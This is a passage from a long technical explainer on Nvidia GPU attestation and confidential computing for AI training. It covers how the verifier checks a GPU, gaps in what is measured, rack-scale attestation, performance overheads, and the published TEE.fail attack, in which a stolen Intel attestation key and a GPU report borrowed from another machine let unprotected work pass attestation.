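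1. It generates a random 32-byte nonce and fetches the GPU's certificates.
2. It checks the signatures in the chain, up to its own copy of the root certificate, and asks Nvidia's status service whether any of the certificates has been revoked.
3. It sends the nonce to the GPU through the driver. The GPU returns a signed report with the nonce, 64 measurement records, and a block of data that identifies the driver and VBIOS versions. Each record has a hash of one measured component, such as a firmware program or a configuration.
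4. It checks the report's signature with the public key in the attestation certificate, and checks that the nonce is the one it sent.
5. It fetches two reference files from Nvidia, one for the driver version and one for the VBIOS version named in the report. Nvidia calls these files Reference Integrity Manifests (RIMs). Each has its own signature and certificate chain, which the verifier also checks for revocation.
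6. It compares the measurements in the report with the values in the reference files.
7. If everything passes, it reports success, and the customer can allow the GPU to accept work.

The comparison in step 6 succeeds only if, for every record the reference files cover, the hash in the record is one that the files allow for it. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists the results that the verifier returns, the verifier also checks that the two files don't both cover the same record.

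Another check in that list compares a firmware identifier in the GPU's certificate with the one in the report. This could matter if an attacker got malicious firmware signed with a stolen key, because that firmware might also help produce the report. If the report contained the malicious firmware's real identifier, the reference files should expose it. If it contained the genuine firmware's identifier instead, it wouldn't match the certificate. This works only if the GPU creates the certificate before the malicious firmware takes control, and Gu and colleagues' description of the start-up doesn't make clear whether it does.

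The verifier must also protect the revocation check from replay, because the cloud company controls the network and could resend an old reply that listed a certificate as good before it was revoked. The verifier therefore includes a fresh nonce in each status request. The cloud company can still block the request, but the verifier then gets no confirmation and should refuse the GPU.

In step 7, the customer's software must explicitly mark the GPU as ready, because a successful check doesn't do this automatically. In confidential mode, the GPU runs no workloads until then, according to NVIDIA. A badly written start-up script could presumably mark the GPU as ready without waiting for the result of the check, so the protection also depends on the customer's own code.

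NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the process for one Blackwell GPU as identical to that for an H100. Intel (2026), whose attestation service also handles Nvidia GPUs, publishes a sample result for Blackwell. The certificates for the reference files expire in late 2027, but those behind the GPU's report expire in 9999, so in practice Nvidia can withdraw a GPU's identity only by revoking its certificates.

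### Four cases

Suppose a customer rents an H100 and requires a successful attestation before loading any weights. The table shows the expected results for a normal GPU and for four problems, based on Nvidia's list of checks.

| Case | Report signature | Nonce | VBIOS reference file's certificate | Measurements | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current, genuine VBIOS | Valid | Matches | Valid | Match | Success |
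| Modified VBIOS that still starts | Valid | Matches | Valid | Don't match | Failure |
| Outdated but genuine VBIOS | Valid | Matches | Valid | Match | Success |
| Genuine VBIOS whose reference file Nvidia has revoked | Valid | Matches | Revoked | Match | Failure |
| Old report, replayed | Valid | Doesn't match | Valid | Match | Failure |

Secure boot should stop most modified VBIOS images before the GPU can report anything. If one gets through, the verifier will detect it only if the change affects something the GPU measures.

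A mismatch can also have a harmless cause. Nvidia's repair procedure for some Hopper GPUs permanently disables faulty memory channels through the fuses, which changes the measurements. According to Nvidia, a repaired GPU can therefore fail attestation with drivers older than 550.127.05 even though nobody has tampered with it. Nvidia advises customers to update the driver and, until then, to refer their security teams to its notice.

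A team that gets used to explaining away mismatches could miss a real attack. Knowing which records failed would help. Nvidia's list includes the numbers of the mismatched records in version 1 of its online results but not in version 3.

An outdated VBIOS can pass attestation because the verifier fetches the reference file for whatever version the GPU reports. NVIDIA's list gives 96.00.9F.00.01 as an example version, but NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* require a version beginning with 96.00.D9 or later for confidential mode on a single H100. A GPU with the older version could still match the reference file for that version, even if the newer release fixed a security flaw.

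The signed report includes the GPU's firmware version, so the verifier can check it. The customer has to set a minimum version and reject anything older. For a Hopper board, a sensible minimum would exclude firmware up to 1.7.1, which has the debug-access flaw that Nvidia disclosed in September 2025.

Nvidia can withdraw its approval of a firmware version by revoking the certificate for that version's reference file. Verifiers then stop accepting the version, but the GPU still starts with it, so a customer who needs it can keep using it. Raising the minimum version in the chip's fuses is stricter, because it stops the GPU from starting with older firmware.

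NVIDIA can also put a certificate on hold, in which case the verifier adds a warning to the result. Customers should decide in advance whether to accept a GPU with this warning, because software that checks only for success or failure may ignore it. NVIDIA publishes the status of the reference files in its compatibility table.

A verifier can detect a replayed report only by checking its nonce. A correct nonce doesn't establish which server the GPU is in, so a fresh report could still come from a genuine GPU in another server.

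### Checking locally or through Nvidia

The customer can run the verifier inside the CVM or send the report to Nvidia's online service, which returns a signed result. Running the verifier locally avoids depending on Nvidia's service for each decision, but anyone outside the CVM, such as a company that lends its data to the customer, would have to trust that copy of the verifier. A signed result from Nvidia is easier to pass on.

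Local checking still depends on Nvidia. Intel can run a local verifier in its own service, but that verifier gets its reference files and revocation status from Nvidia. If Intel doesn't use the local verifier, it checks the CPU's evidence itself and forwards the GPU's report to Nvidia. Intel signs the combined result, which includes no independent assessment of the GPU.

Relying on Nvidia's online service also makes attestation less reliable. If that service is slow or unavailable, Intel issues no result, and the nonce may expire before the customer can try again. A company that required attestation before every training job could have idle GPUs because of a fault at Nvidia. Accepting unattested GPUs during an outage would be worse, because an attacker who controls the server's network can fake an outage.

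In either case, Nvidia issues the GPU's identity, signs its firmware, publishes the expected hashes and decides what to revoke, so attestation offers little protection against a malicious insider at Nvidia.

### What the measurements leave out

Attestation doesn't check the driver running on the CPU, even though one of the two reference files is for the "driver". In the Nvidia forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reported compiling and loading a modified kernel driver and still passing attestation. The reply explained that the GPU measures its fuses, its VBIOS and the firmware that the driver loads onto it, but not the driver itself.

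This is a serious gap if nothing else checks the driver, because the driver holds the session keys for communicating with the GPU. A malicious driver could leak those keys, and the GPU's report would still pass verification.

The GPU's report also doesn't cover the training code or the CUDA libraries, which programs use to run calculations on the GPU. An altered training script could send the weights to an attacker even if the GPU passes every check.

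The CPU has to attest this software separately. Intel recommends checking the CPU and GPU together and warns that GPU-only attestation isn't a complete solution. The CPU's report covers the CVM, but the customer has to make sure it also covers the files on the CVM's disk. The forum user suggested Linux features that check files against known hashes before they are used. Software that the CVM downloads later needs a separate check.

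The measurements cover only part of the GPU's state. Hashing all of its memory and registers would be impractical, and most of their contents change constantly, so Nvidia selected the registers that matter most for security. Some records also log security events and settings, so a later report from the same GPU may differ from the first.

NVIDIA recommends regular attestation before deploying workloads. Repeated attestation would detect that a GPU had restarted with different firmware since the last check, but it would probably not detect an attacker who exploited a bug in GSP-RM without changing its code.

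Attestation can't reveal an unknown flaw in approved firmware, but once someone reports the flaw, a company can use the version numbers to find every GPU that still needs the update.

### GPUs outside confidential mode

Many operators do not need to protect data from their own administrators but still want to know whether someone has tampered with their GPUs' firmware. As of 2026, whether they can attest a GPU without turning on confidential mode depends on the GPU's generation.

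Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's free monitoring service for data-centre GPUs, became generally available in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). Nvidia's *RPM Installation* states that the service can attest Blackwell and newer GPUs on systems outside confidential mode. It can monitor Hopper GPUs, including the H100, but can't attest them.

Nvidia's attestation toolkit also lists "general GPU attestation" outside confidential mode, but it describes the required hardware only as "a supported NVIDIA GPU". An H100 owner therefore has no clearly documented way to attest the GPU in ordinary mode.

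According to Nvidia, Fleet Intelligence uses a program on the server to collect the GPU's signed measurements and send them to Nvidia's online service, daily or on demand. An intruder who controlled the server could block a report but couldn't forge the GPU's signature, so a missing report should count as a warning. A successful report in this mode is evidence only about the firmware, since an administrator can still read the GPU's memory.

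A customer also can't get full protection by attaching an H100 in ordinary mode to a CVM, because the CPU stops the GPU from accessing the CVM's private memory. Somebody could in theory modify the open driver to use shared memory instead, but this is unsupported, according to a reply in the forum thread *Is it possible for an H100 without CC mode to run*.

### What the host can still see and change

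After an H100 passes attestation, the customer still relies on confidential mode to keep the cloud company out. Gu and colleagues tested how well it does this on a server with two AMD processors and eight H100s. They used driver versions from the 550 and 570 series and assigned one GPU to a CVM, because confidential mode on their server didn't yet support several at once.

The scan covered the H100's entire 16 MB control register space, four bytes at a time. The full results show how much the firewall changes.

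| Result of the read | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |
| Zero | About 12% | 99.78% |

Gu and colleagues say in their conference slides that this hides 99.78% of the control registers. That figure slightly overstates the firewall's effect, because most of the fields returned only error codes or zeros with confidential mode off. The number of fields with a non-zero value is a better measure, and it fell from about 333,000 to 1,042. A zero is also ambiguous, since the register could be hidden, missing or actually set to zero.

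The host needs some access to manage the GPU. The researchers asked Nvidia to explain what the exposed registers do and why the host needs them.

The GPU can't read the CVM's private memory, so the two exchange data through a shared area that the host can also read and write. The sender has to encrypt or sign anything sensitive before putting it there. The driver and the GPU derive 44 keys for this purpose from the secret they agreed on at the start.

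| What travels | Protected | Exposed to the host |
|---|---|---|
| Driver commands to the GSP | Contents of commands and replies | Queue positions, sequence numbers and sizes |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Contents | Timing, which gives a hint of the size |
| Reports of GPU memory faults | Contents | A counter that changes with each new fault |
| Operations that manage memory shared by CPU and GPU | Most commands and progress signals | The queue used for the initial set-up |
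| Commands to wipe GPU memory | Integrity of the commands | Contents of the commands, and the completion signals |
| Data and programs sent by CUDA | Unknown | Unknown |

The most serious finding concerns the driver's commands to the GSP. The commands are encrypted, so a host can't read them or write valid ones, but it can read and change the unencrypted numbers that mark which command comes next. Gu and colleagues conclude that an attacker could make the GSP skip, repeat or reorder commands. They confirmed the exposure by reading the shared memory from the host, but they don't describe a test in which the GSP carried out commands in the wrong order.

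In a training run, this would probably be more useful for causing crashes than for quietly changing the results, because the attacker would be rearranging commands without seeing their contents. The exposed sizes do leak some information, since a command that takes up more than one place in the queue is often easy to identify.

Memory wiping has a similar weakness. The driver signs its commands, so the host can't alter them. But the completion signal is unprotected, because SEC2, which wipes the memory, can decrypt data but not encrypt it. A forged signal might make the driver treat memory as clean too early, although the researchers didn't test this.

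The set-up queue is exposed, and a host might redirect the GPU to a different list of commands. But SEC2 would still check the signature on each command and should reject any that the driver hadn't signed.

The timing leak is minor. The researchers logged 4,394 transfers between the CPU and the GSP over the life of one CVM. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, but transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer, so the host could distinguish large transfers from small ones.

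The biggest gap in the study concerns CUDA, which uses closed-source code to move the training data and model weights. The researchers saw CUDA fetch keys for encrypted transfers, which suggests that it encrypts the data, but they marked the data's confidentiality and integrity as unknown. They conclude in their slides that confidential mode "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it". The claim that it secures bulk data is probably true, but it goes further than their evidence.

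### Nvidia's response and the closed design

Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to Nvidia's product security team. Their paper doesn't mention a reply. They recommend encrypting the exposed queue information and either making transfer times uniform or adding random delays.

The researchers found one improvement in newer drivers. Older versions signed the wiping commands with a key that also had other uses, while newer ones have two keys reserved for wiping. The driver doesn't yet use the second key, which the researchers speculate Nvidia may intend for encrypting the commands. They don't link the change to their report.

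A more thorough solution would let the GPU access the CVM's private memory directly over an encrypted connection, so that less information would have to pass through the shared area. Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, added initial support for encrypting that connection. According to the paper, Hopper and Blackwell still used the shared area with Nvidia's 590-series drivers.

The researchers mainly complain that outsiders can't properly inspect the design. Nvidia shows the GPU's security processors in diagrams but hardly documents what they do. Its patents contain more detail, but in broad legal language that covers many designs. Most of the software is closed, and the open parts are complicated because Nvidia added confidential mode to many older mechanisms, each of which moves data in its own way.

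Attestation can confirm that an H100 started the firmware Nvidia approved, but customers, too, have to rely on Nvidia's account of what most of that firmware does.

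## Attestation across servers and racks used for training

Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 GPUs, and attesting one of them would have revealed little about the others. Nvidia's confidential mode at first allowed only one GPU in each confidential virtual machine (CVM). GPUs in this single-GPU version can't exchange data directly, according to NVIDIA (2025). That makes it unsuitable for training large models, because the GPUs must constantly share intermediate results. Nvidia later extended the mode to eight GPUs and then designed a whole rack to support it.

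| System | GPUs protected together | Links between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| H100, single-GPU mode | 1 | Not available |
| H100 or H200 server, Protected PCIe mode | 8 | Unencrypted |
| B200 or B300 server | Up to 8 | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | 72 | Encrypted |

### Eight GPUs in one virtual machine

Nvidia's Protected PCIe gives one confidential virtual machine (CVM) control of all eight GPUs in a Hopper server and of the four NVSwitches, the chips that route traffic between the GPUs. It encrypts data sent between the CPU and the GPUs over PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and other devices. To improve performance, Nvidia left data unencrypted on NVLink, its fast connection between GPUs.

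Parts of the model's calculations therefore cross these links in readable form. An intruder with only software access should have trouble reaching this data, since the CVM controls both the switches and the GPUs. Someone who attached equipment to the circuit board or altered a switch's firmware might be able to read it. Attestation in this mode also covers the switches, which reduces the risk from altered firmware.

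Protected PCIe can't replace its encryption keys while the CVM is running, which is another problem for long training runs. NVIDIA warns in its 2025 release notes that an attacker could record the encrypted traffic and try to break the key. The encryption also needs a fresh number for every message, and the application crashes if these numbers run out. The operator has to restart the CVM to get new keys. Restarting is probably only a nuisance, since large runs save their progress regularly and often restart after hardware failures.

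Blackwell servers also encrypt NVLink. Nertney and Mandakolathur described this in August 2025, but Nvidia's release notes from the same month listed only single-GPU support for Blackwell. By 2026, Nvidia's *Release Notes* for running containers in confidential mode included multi-GPU support for the B200, and a later version added the B300. Every GPU in the server must be in confidential mode, and a multi-GPU CVM must take all of them. A cloud company therefore can't split a server between two customers by giving each four GPUs, but this doesn't affect large training runs, which use whole servers.

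### Direct encrypted access with TDISP and IDE

On these servers, the CPU and GPUs still exchange data through shared memory. Two industry standards could remove this detour.

The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) defines how a CVM admits a device:

1. The CVM checks the device's identity and measurements.
2. The device locks its configuration, so that the host can't change it unnoticed.
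3. The CVM checks the locked configuration and accepts the device. The CPU then lets the device access the CVM's private memory directly.

Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protects the PCIe connection. Hardware at each end encrypts the data and adds a code that reveals any change, so equipment attached to the wires can't read the data or alter it unnoticed.

The CPU and the GPU must both support the two standards, and any PCIe switch between them must be able to forward the encrypted traffic. In 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur presented this as a future option for Blackwell. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid wrote in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for the kind of B200 server they tested.

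The delay matters for training because a large run has to send data between servers. Normally, a network card can read and write GPU memory directly, a feature Nvidia calls GPUDirect RDMA. Confidential mode blocks this, so the data has to pass through the CPU at both ends. Asad and Grunseid expect direct transfers to work again once both the GPU and the network card support TDISP. The CVM would then have to trust the network card as well.

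### Rack-scale support in late 2026

The Vera Rubin NVL72 contains 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs. VentureBeat describes it as the first rack-scale system with confidential computing across the CPUs, the GPUs and NVLink.

Nvidia's earlier racks combine Blackwell GPUs with its Arm-based Grace CPU. According to a reply in the forum thread *Does the Grace CPU support Arm CCA?*, Nvidia finalized Grace's design before Arm had fully ratified its confidential computing standard. Tom's Hardware calls Vera's support "a notable advance over Grace". The Grace racks therefore probably can't offer the same protection, even though their GPUs have a confidential mode.

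On May 31, 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced that production shipments of Vera Rubin would begin in the fall, so no customer can have had these racks for more than a few months. Attestation can only detect tampering, not prevent it, so the announcement's claim that attestation ensures the system is "tamper-proof" goes too far.

A rack is also much smaller than a training cluster. A run the size of Meta's would need 223 of these racks, and data traveling between them would still depend on the network.

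### Why every part needs its own identity

During training, each group of GPUs typically works on different examples and calculates a gradient, the correction it proposes for the model's weights. The groups then average their gradients:

*g* = (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ) / *n*

Attesting 99.9% of the GPUs doesn't protect the result from the remaining 0.1%, because every group applies the same average gradient. If one of *n* groups adds an error *e* to its gradient, the average changes by *e*/*n*, and the error reaches every copy of the model. With 1,000 groups, an attacker who controlled one would have to make the error 1,000 times larger to change the average by *e*. A very large gradient might trigger an alarm, but a small error repeated over thousands of steps would be harder to notice.

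A compromised GPU could also leak whatever part of the model it holds. In some set-ups, a small group of GPUs holds a complete copy.

Switches and network cards run firmware too. In a Protected PCIe server, a switch with altered firmware could read or change the unencrypted traffic that passes through it. On Blackwell, NVLink encryption should limit such a switch to blocking or delaying traffic.

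A network card may be even more useful to an attacker when confidential mode is off. With GPUDirect RDMA, altered firmware on the card could copy model weights from the GPU's memory and send them out without help from the server's operating system. Confidential mode removes this direct access. If the CVM also encrypts the data before passing it to the card, the card can interfere with delivery but can't read the data.

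Each part needs its own identity key so the operator can tell which part produced a report, and so an attacker who extracts one key can't impersonate the other parts. Each type of part also needs its own reference measurements, because a network card and a GPU run different firmware.

Nvidia now supports attestation for much of its networking hardware. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers the NVLink 6 switch, the ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 network adapters, and the BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors. These devices report their measurements through SPDM, the same protocol the GPUs use. Nvidia publishes the expected values in a standard format, CoRIM, and customers can build their own verifiers to compare the measurements with those values.

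Checking each part separately doesn't prove that the parts belong to the same machine. An attacker could replace one GPU in a 72-GPU rack with an altered one and forward its attestation requests to a genuine GPU elsewhere. The genuine GPU would sign each fresh nonce, so the verifier would receive 72 valid reports even though only 71 came from GPUs in the rack. To prevent this, the parts would need to prove that they are connected to each other, for example by tying the keys for their encrypted links to the identities in their reports.

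In a June 2026 conference talk on attesting whole racks, Nvidia engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) listed relay and substitution attacks among the remaining problems. They also mentioned inconsistent implementations across the industry and gaps in the standards for attestation policies, the rules for deciding which results to accept.

A training cluster also produces a lot of attestation reports. A cluster with 16,000 GPUs in eight-GPU Hopper servers also has 8,000 NVSwitches. At 64 measurement records each, the GPUs alone would produce about a million records in every round of checks. Computers can compare these easily, but people have to investigate the exceptions. If one GPU in 1,000 failed the check for a harmless reason, such as a repair that changed its measurements, the operator would have 16 cases to investigate each round. The operator would also have to attest any replacement server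 before it joined the run.

### What confidential mode costs

Two 2026 benchmarks measured how much confidential mode slows Blackwell GPUs. Asad and Grunseid tested inference (running a finished model) and training on one server with eight B200s and Intel CPUs. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* covers only inference, on B300s. NVIDIA and Confidential.ai, which employs Asad and Grunseid, probably both benefit if customers adopt the technology, but both benchmarks include results that are worse than their headlines.

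| Inference workload | Hardware | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) | 4 B200s | 1.5% |
| Same model | 8 B200s | 2.8–3.6% |
| Same model, short answers of 256 tokens | 8 B200s | 14.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, standard software | 1 B200 | 34–39% |
| Qwen 3.5 (397 billion parameters), Nvidia's test | B300 server | 1.0–7.5% |

Nvidia advertises 98% of normal performance. Only two of its 14 test configurations reached that, and the average loss was about 4%.

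The large loss on Qwen3-8B comes mostly from software. Normally, the GPU can start on the next step while each new token goes back to the CPU, but in confidential mode it has to wait. Asad and Grunseid moved this transfer to a background task, and the loss on a single GPU then dropped below 1% in most tests.

Each instruction from the CPU to the GPU also takes longer in confidential mode, about 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.5. Sending many instructions as one bundle avoids most of this delay. In a synthetic test with about 181 instructions per step, confidential mode made each step 2.4 times as long when the CPU sent the instructions separately, but only 4% longer when it sent them together.

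Training was slower for a different reason.

| Training workload on 8 B200s | Normal time | Confidential time | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model, 41 billion parameters | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| Mixture-of-experts model, about 43 billion parameters | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |
| The dense model in FP8, a more compact number format | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |

Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole increase to encrypted traffic between the GPUs, because the calculations ran at normal speed. In a separate test on four B200s, the operation that adds up results across GPUs slowed from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second, a drop of about 16%, although their table gives it as 10%. Better software can't remove this slowdown as easily as it did for inference.

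The paper's summary figure of 10 to 13% for training overhead leaves out the FP8 result. There is some reason to discount that result, because FP8 is supposed to speed up training, but here it was slower than the standard format even without confidential mode. The set-up may have been poorly tuned.

A 13% increase would add about 12 days to a 90-day run. A cluster would probably lose more time, because these tests used one server and didn't measure traffic between servers. In confidential mode, that traffic has to take the encrypted path through the CPU, which Asad and Grunseid measured at about 10 gigabytes per second for each GPU. For comparison, Nvidia advertises network speeds of up to 100 gigabytes (800 gigabits) per second for the BlueField-4 processors in Vera Rubin systems.

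This overhead comes from encryption and isolation. Attestation adds almost nothing to a long training run, since the GPU only produces a signed report at start-up and perhaps once a day afterwards. Attesting GPUs in ordinary mode would therefore avoid most of the overhead.

### Nvidia's tools for checking a fleet

Fleet Intelligence, the monitoring service that can attest Blackwell GPUs in ordinary mode, is the closest Nvidia has to a tool for attestation across training servers and racks. Its program on each server also tracks errors, temperatures and power use, and checks that drivers, firmware and settings are the same across the fleet. Nvidia designed the program so that it cannot change the server's configuration, and publishes its source code so customers can see what data it collects. The service draws on Nvidia's experience with hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own cloud.

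A dashboard lists the integrity status of every GPU, which makes it easier to find one unusual GPU among thousands. The tool also collects data about NVLink and the network, but Nvidia describes the integrity checks only for GPUs, so the operator of a training cluster would need separate checks for switches and network cards. A daily check could also miss firmware that an attacker installed after one check and removed before the next.

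The service sends its data to Nvidia's cloud, and a developer with secret training clusters might not accept that. Nertney and Gilson's talk also covered out-of-band attestation, which doesn't go through the server's main operating system. That would help when an intruder controls the server and can block its reports.

### Who attests training clusters

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* advised AI developers to use confidential computing to protect weights during use. That year, OpenAI also called for security features in AI accelerators that would let users verify cryptographically that a GPU is genuine and unaltered.

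Nvidia's May 2026 announcement names 11 cloud companies that are adopting its confidential computing, including Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and SpaceXAI. It doesn't say whether they will use it for training, and mostly discusses protecting customers' data and AI agents in shared data centres. Another Nvidia press release lists Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among the organizations expected to adopt Rubin, but a company that buys hardware with a confidential mode may not switch it on.

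The cloud companies Lambda and IREN tried Fleet Intelligence before its general release. Lambda's chief scientist praised the alerts and reports but didn't mention attestation in the published quote.

None of these statements shows that a frontier developer attests the GPUs it uses for training. Some developers may do so privately, since companies rarely publish details of their defences. Others may have decided that confidential mode isn't worth the overhead in a data centre they control. Some large training runs also use Google or Amazon chips, which Nvidia's tools don't cover.

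Attesting only some GPUs would leave gaps. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by elsiejang1, points out that model weights are only as secure as the least secure chip and data centre that handle them. If a developer moved the same weights between Blackwell and Hopper clusters in ordinary mode, Fleet Intelligence could attest only the Blackwell GPUs, and a thief could target the Hopper ones.

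## TEE.fail and the borrowed GPU attestation report

A customer who uses a confidential GPU has to trust two signed reports, one from the GPU and one from the CPU that isolates the customer's confidential virtual machine (CVM). In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix announced that they could forge the CPU's report and pair it with a genuine report from a GPU in another computer. The pair passed attestation while the work ran without any protection.

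They named the attack TEE.fail. A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is a hardware-isolated area for running programs, and a CVM is one kind.

### Why repeatable encryption leaks

The CPU encrypts a CVM's data before writing it to the server's memory modules. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues watched this traffic with an interposer, a device that sits between a memory module and its slot. They put the cost of their equipment at under $1,000, compared with about $170,000 in earlier work. Theirs was the first attack of this kind on DDR5, the memory in current servers.

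The attacker also has to control the operating system, as the server's owner normally does. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, gives the attack time as about 15 minutes, while Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a press report that gives it as three minutes.

The interposer sees only encrypted data, and the researchers didn't break the encryption itself. The weakness is that Intel's and AMD's server CPUs encrypt in a repeatable way:

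*ciphertext* = E(*key*, *address*, *data*)

As long as the key stays the same, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. For example, if a program repeatedly writes either "yes" or "no" to one address, an observer might see the ciphertexts A, A, B, A. The observer can't decrypt them but knows that the third value was different. If the observer also learns that the first value was "yes", they can work out the other three.

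A similar pattern can reveal a signing key. Each signature uses a new secret number, and anyone who learns that number can calculate the private key from the signature. The signing program looks up values in a small table in an order that depends on the secret number. The researchers recognized the table's entries by their ciphertexts and recovered an Intel attestation key by observing a single signing operation.

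Some earlier Intel chips didn't have this weakness. SGX, Intel's older technology for protecting individual programs, originally ran on PC processors and mixed a value that changed with every write into the encryption, so the same data looked different each time. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), Intel discontinued that version partly because it was slow. Chuang and colleagues add that the change raised the amount of memory a CPU could protect from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. A server that trains large models needs far more than 512 megabytes, so Intel couldn't just return to the old design.

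According to Chuang and colleagues, the move to servers also removed protection against replay, in which an attacker puts old encrypted data back into memory. Asad and Grunseid, however, say the hardware detects replay. That may be true when an attacker controls only the software, but it overstates the protection against one who can reach the memory modules.

In a comment under Schneier's post, a reader quotes a stopgap the researchers suggested for sensitive programs. The program would fill half of every 16-byte block with a changing counter so that the ciphertext stops repeating. This doubles the memory the data needs, which is acceptable for a few keys but not for a whole model.

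### The stolen CPU key

Intel calls the CPU's signed report a quote. Each Intel server has a Provisioning Certification Key, which certifies the keys that sign its quotes. Quotes for SGX and for TDX, Intel's technology for CVMs, both depend on this key.

The researchers extracted the key from a machine that Intel's service rated "UpToDate", its best status. They could then use the key to sign anything, on any computer, including one with no protection switched on. According to the Ritual engineer's post, one of their forged quotes contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at the highest trust level.

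A verifier can't detect such a forgery from the signature, because the signature is valid. Intel can revoke a stolen key's certificate, but only after it learns of the theft.

The AMD result was narrower. AMD's newest server CPUs hide a CVM's encrypted memory from the software that manages the server, but an interposer can still read it. Chuang and colleagues used one to take a signing key from a program inside a CVM. Losing that key would be serious for the program's owner, but it is not the key that signs AMD's attestation reports.

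### The borrowed GPU report

The researchers tested the GPU side with dstack, software from the company Phala for running applications in CVMs. They attacked two applications, one for programming notebooks and one for chatting with a language model. In both, they presented a GPU report from another computer as their own.

The customer's nonce doesn't prevent this kind of relay, because the attacker forwards the nonce to the genuine GPU, and nothing in the signed report ties that GPU to the CVM that is supposed to be using it. The same kind of relay could also hide a swapped GPU in a rack.

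The failure didn't involve Nvidia's firmware keys or secure boot. The researchers didn't forge an Nvidia signature or alter any GPU firmware, and the GPU that produced the report was running what the report listed.

The stolen CPU key is the more serious of the two weaknesses. An attacker with both the key and an H100 wouldn't need to borrow a report, because they could put the H100 in confidential mode and connect it to an ordinary virtual machine whose quote is forged. The GPU's report would be genuine, but the attacker would control the driver and its session keys. Borrowing a report mainly saves the attacker from having to run a confidential GPU.

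A borrowed report is much less useful to an attacker who doesn't have the CPU key. The CPU's quote would then show that the customer's own software was running in the CVM, and that software requests the GPU's report through its own driver. Chuang and colleagues combined the two weaknesses in their demonstration, so it isn't clear what an attacker could do with a borrowed report alone.

### What the chip makers promise

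Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that such physical attacks remain out of scope. The notice covers fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6. Intel also told the researchers that it couldn't fix the encryption hardware with a microcode update. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also treats these attacks as out of scope and states that AMD plans no mitigations.

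Nvidia doesn't appear to have published a similar notice. Nertney and Mandakolathur, writing for Nvidia, said it aimed to stop only basic physical attacks. But Yang's unofficial notes in *GPU TEE* list among Nvidia's goals that interposers on "PCIe and DDR memory cannot leak data or code". If the notes are accurate, Nvidia set out to prevent attacks like TEE.fail. It can't meet that goal alone, though, because the CPU encrypts the server's memory.

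Schneier rejects the vendors' defence and argues that physical access is exactly what secure enclaves are supposed to protect against. The Ritual engineer's post quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google and takes a different view. She considers it a mistake to treat the technology as a way to stop trusting the host altogether. She thinks its purpose is to make it too expensive for anyone to force a cloud company to hand over customers' data.

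Intel and AMD published this limit before the attack, so they didn't break a promise, but other companies built services that relied on a stronger guarantee. Chuang and colleagues point out that server TEEs were designed for data centres with a trusted operator, while many applications use them to avoid trusting the operator. Some blockchain networks, for example, let anyone join with a server that has passed attestation.

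### Proposed repairs

Four proposals deal with different parts of the problem.

| Proposal | Stops a forged CPU quote? | Stops a borrowed GPU report? | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU report inside the CPU's quote | No | Mostly, while the CPU key is safe | In use |
| TDISP | No | Yes, while the CPU key is safe | Not yet shipping for B200 servers in June |
| Proof of Cloud | Yes, if the stolen key belongs to a CPU outside the approved data centres | Not directly | Available on Google Cloud, early elsewhere |
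| Memory encryption that doesn't repeat | Yes, for keys stolen in this way | No | Needs new CPUs |

#### A combined CPU and GPU report

Software in the CVM can collect the GPU's report and have the CPU sign it as part of the quote. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, Targon, which Manifold Labs runs commercially. Some of the paper's authors are Intel employees. Anonymous owners rent out their GPU servers through Targon, and each server must produce a new combined report about every 72 minutes.

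An Intel quote has a 64-byte field that the CVM's software can fill. A GPU report is much longer than that, so the field presumably holds a hash:

*user data* = H(*nonce*, *GPU report*, *server details*)

*quote* = Sign(*CPU's attestation key*, *measurements of the CVM*, *user data*)

If the CPU key is safe, this improves on two separate reports. The measurements show which software was running, and the hash shows which GPU report that software collected, so nobody can swap in a different report afterwards.

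If the attacker has the CPU key, the combined report adds no protection. The attacker can write the expected measurements into a forged quote, add the hash of a borrowed GPU report, and sign the result.

Patidar and colleagues assume that an attacker has full physical control of the server but can't forge attestation signatures. Chuang and colleagues had shown nine months earlier that physical control makes forgery possible, and Targon uses the affected generations of Intel CPUs. Targon's other protections probably wouldn't help. It ties each CVM to the owner's internet address, but an attacker who owns the server can use that address too. It also releases the key to the CVM's encrypted disk after a successful attestation, so a forged quote might unlock the disk.

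Other designs have the same dependence. *C8s* (2026), which attests groups of servers, also includes the GPU's evidence in a combined report and names the CPU as the "attestation trust anchor".

#### Tying the GPU to the CVM

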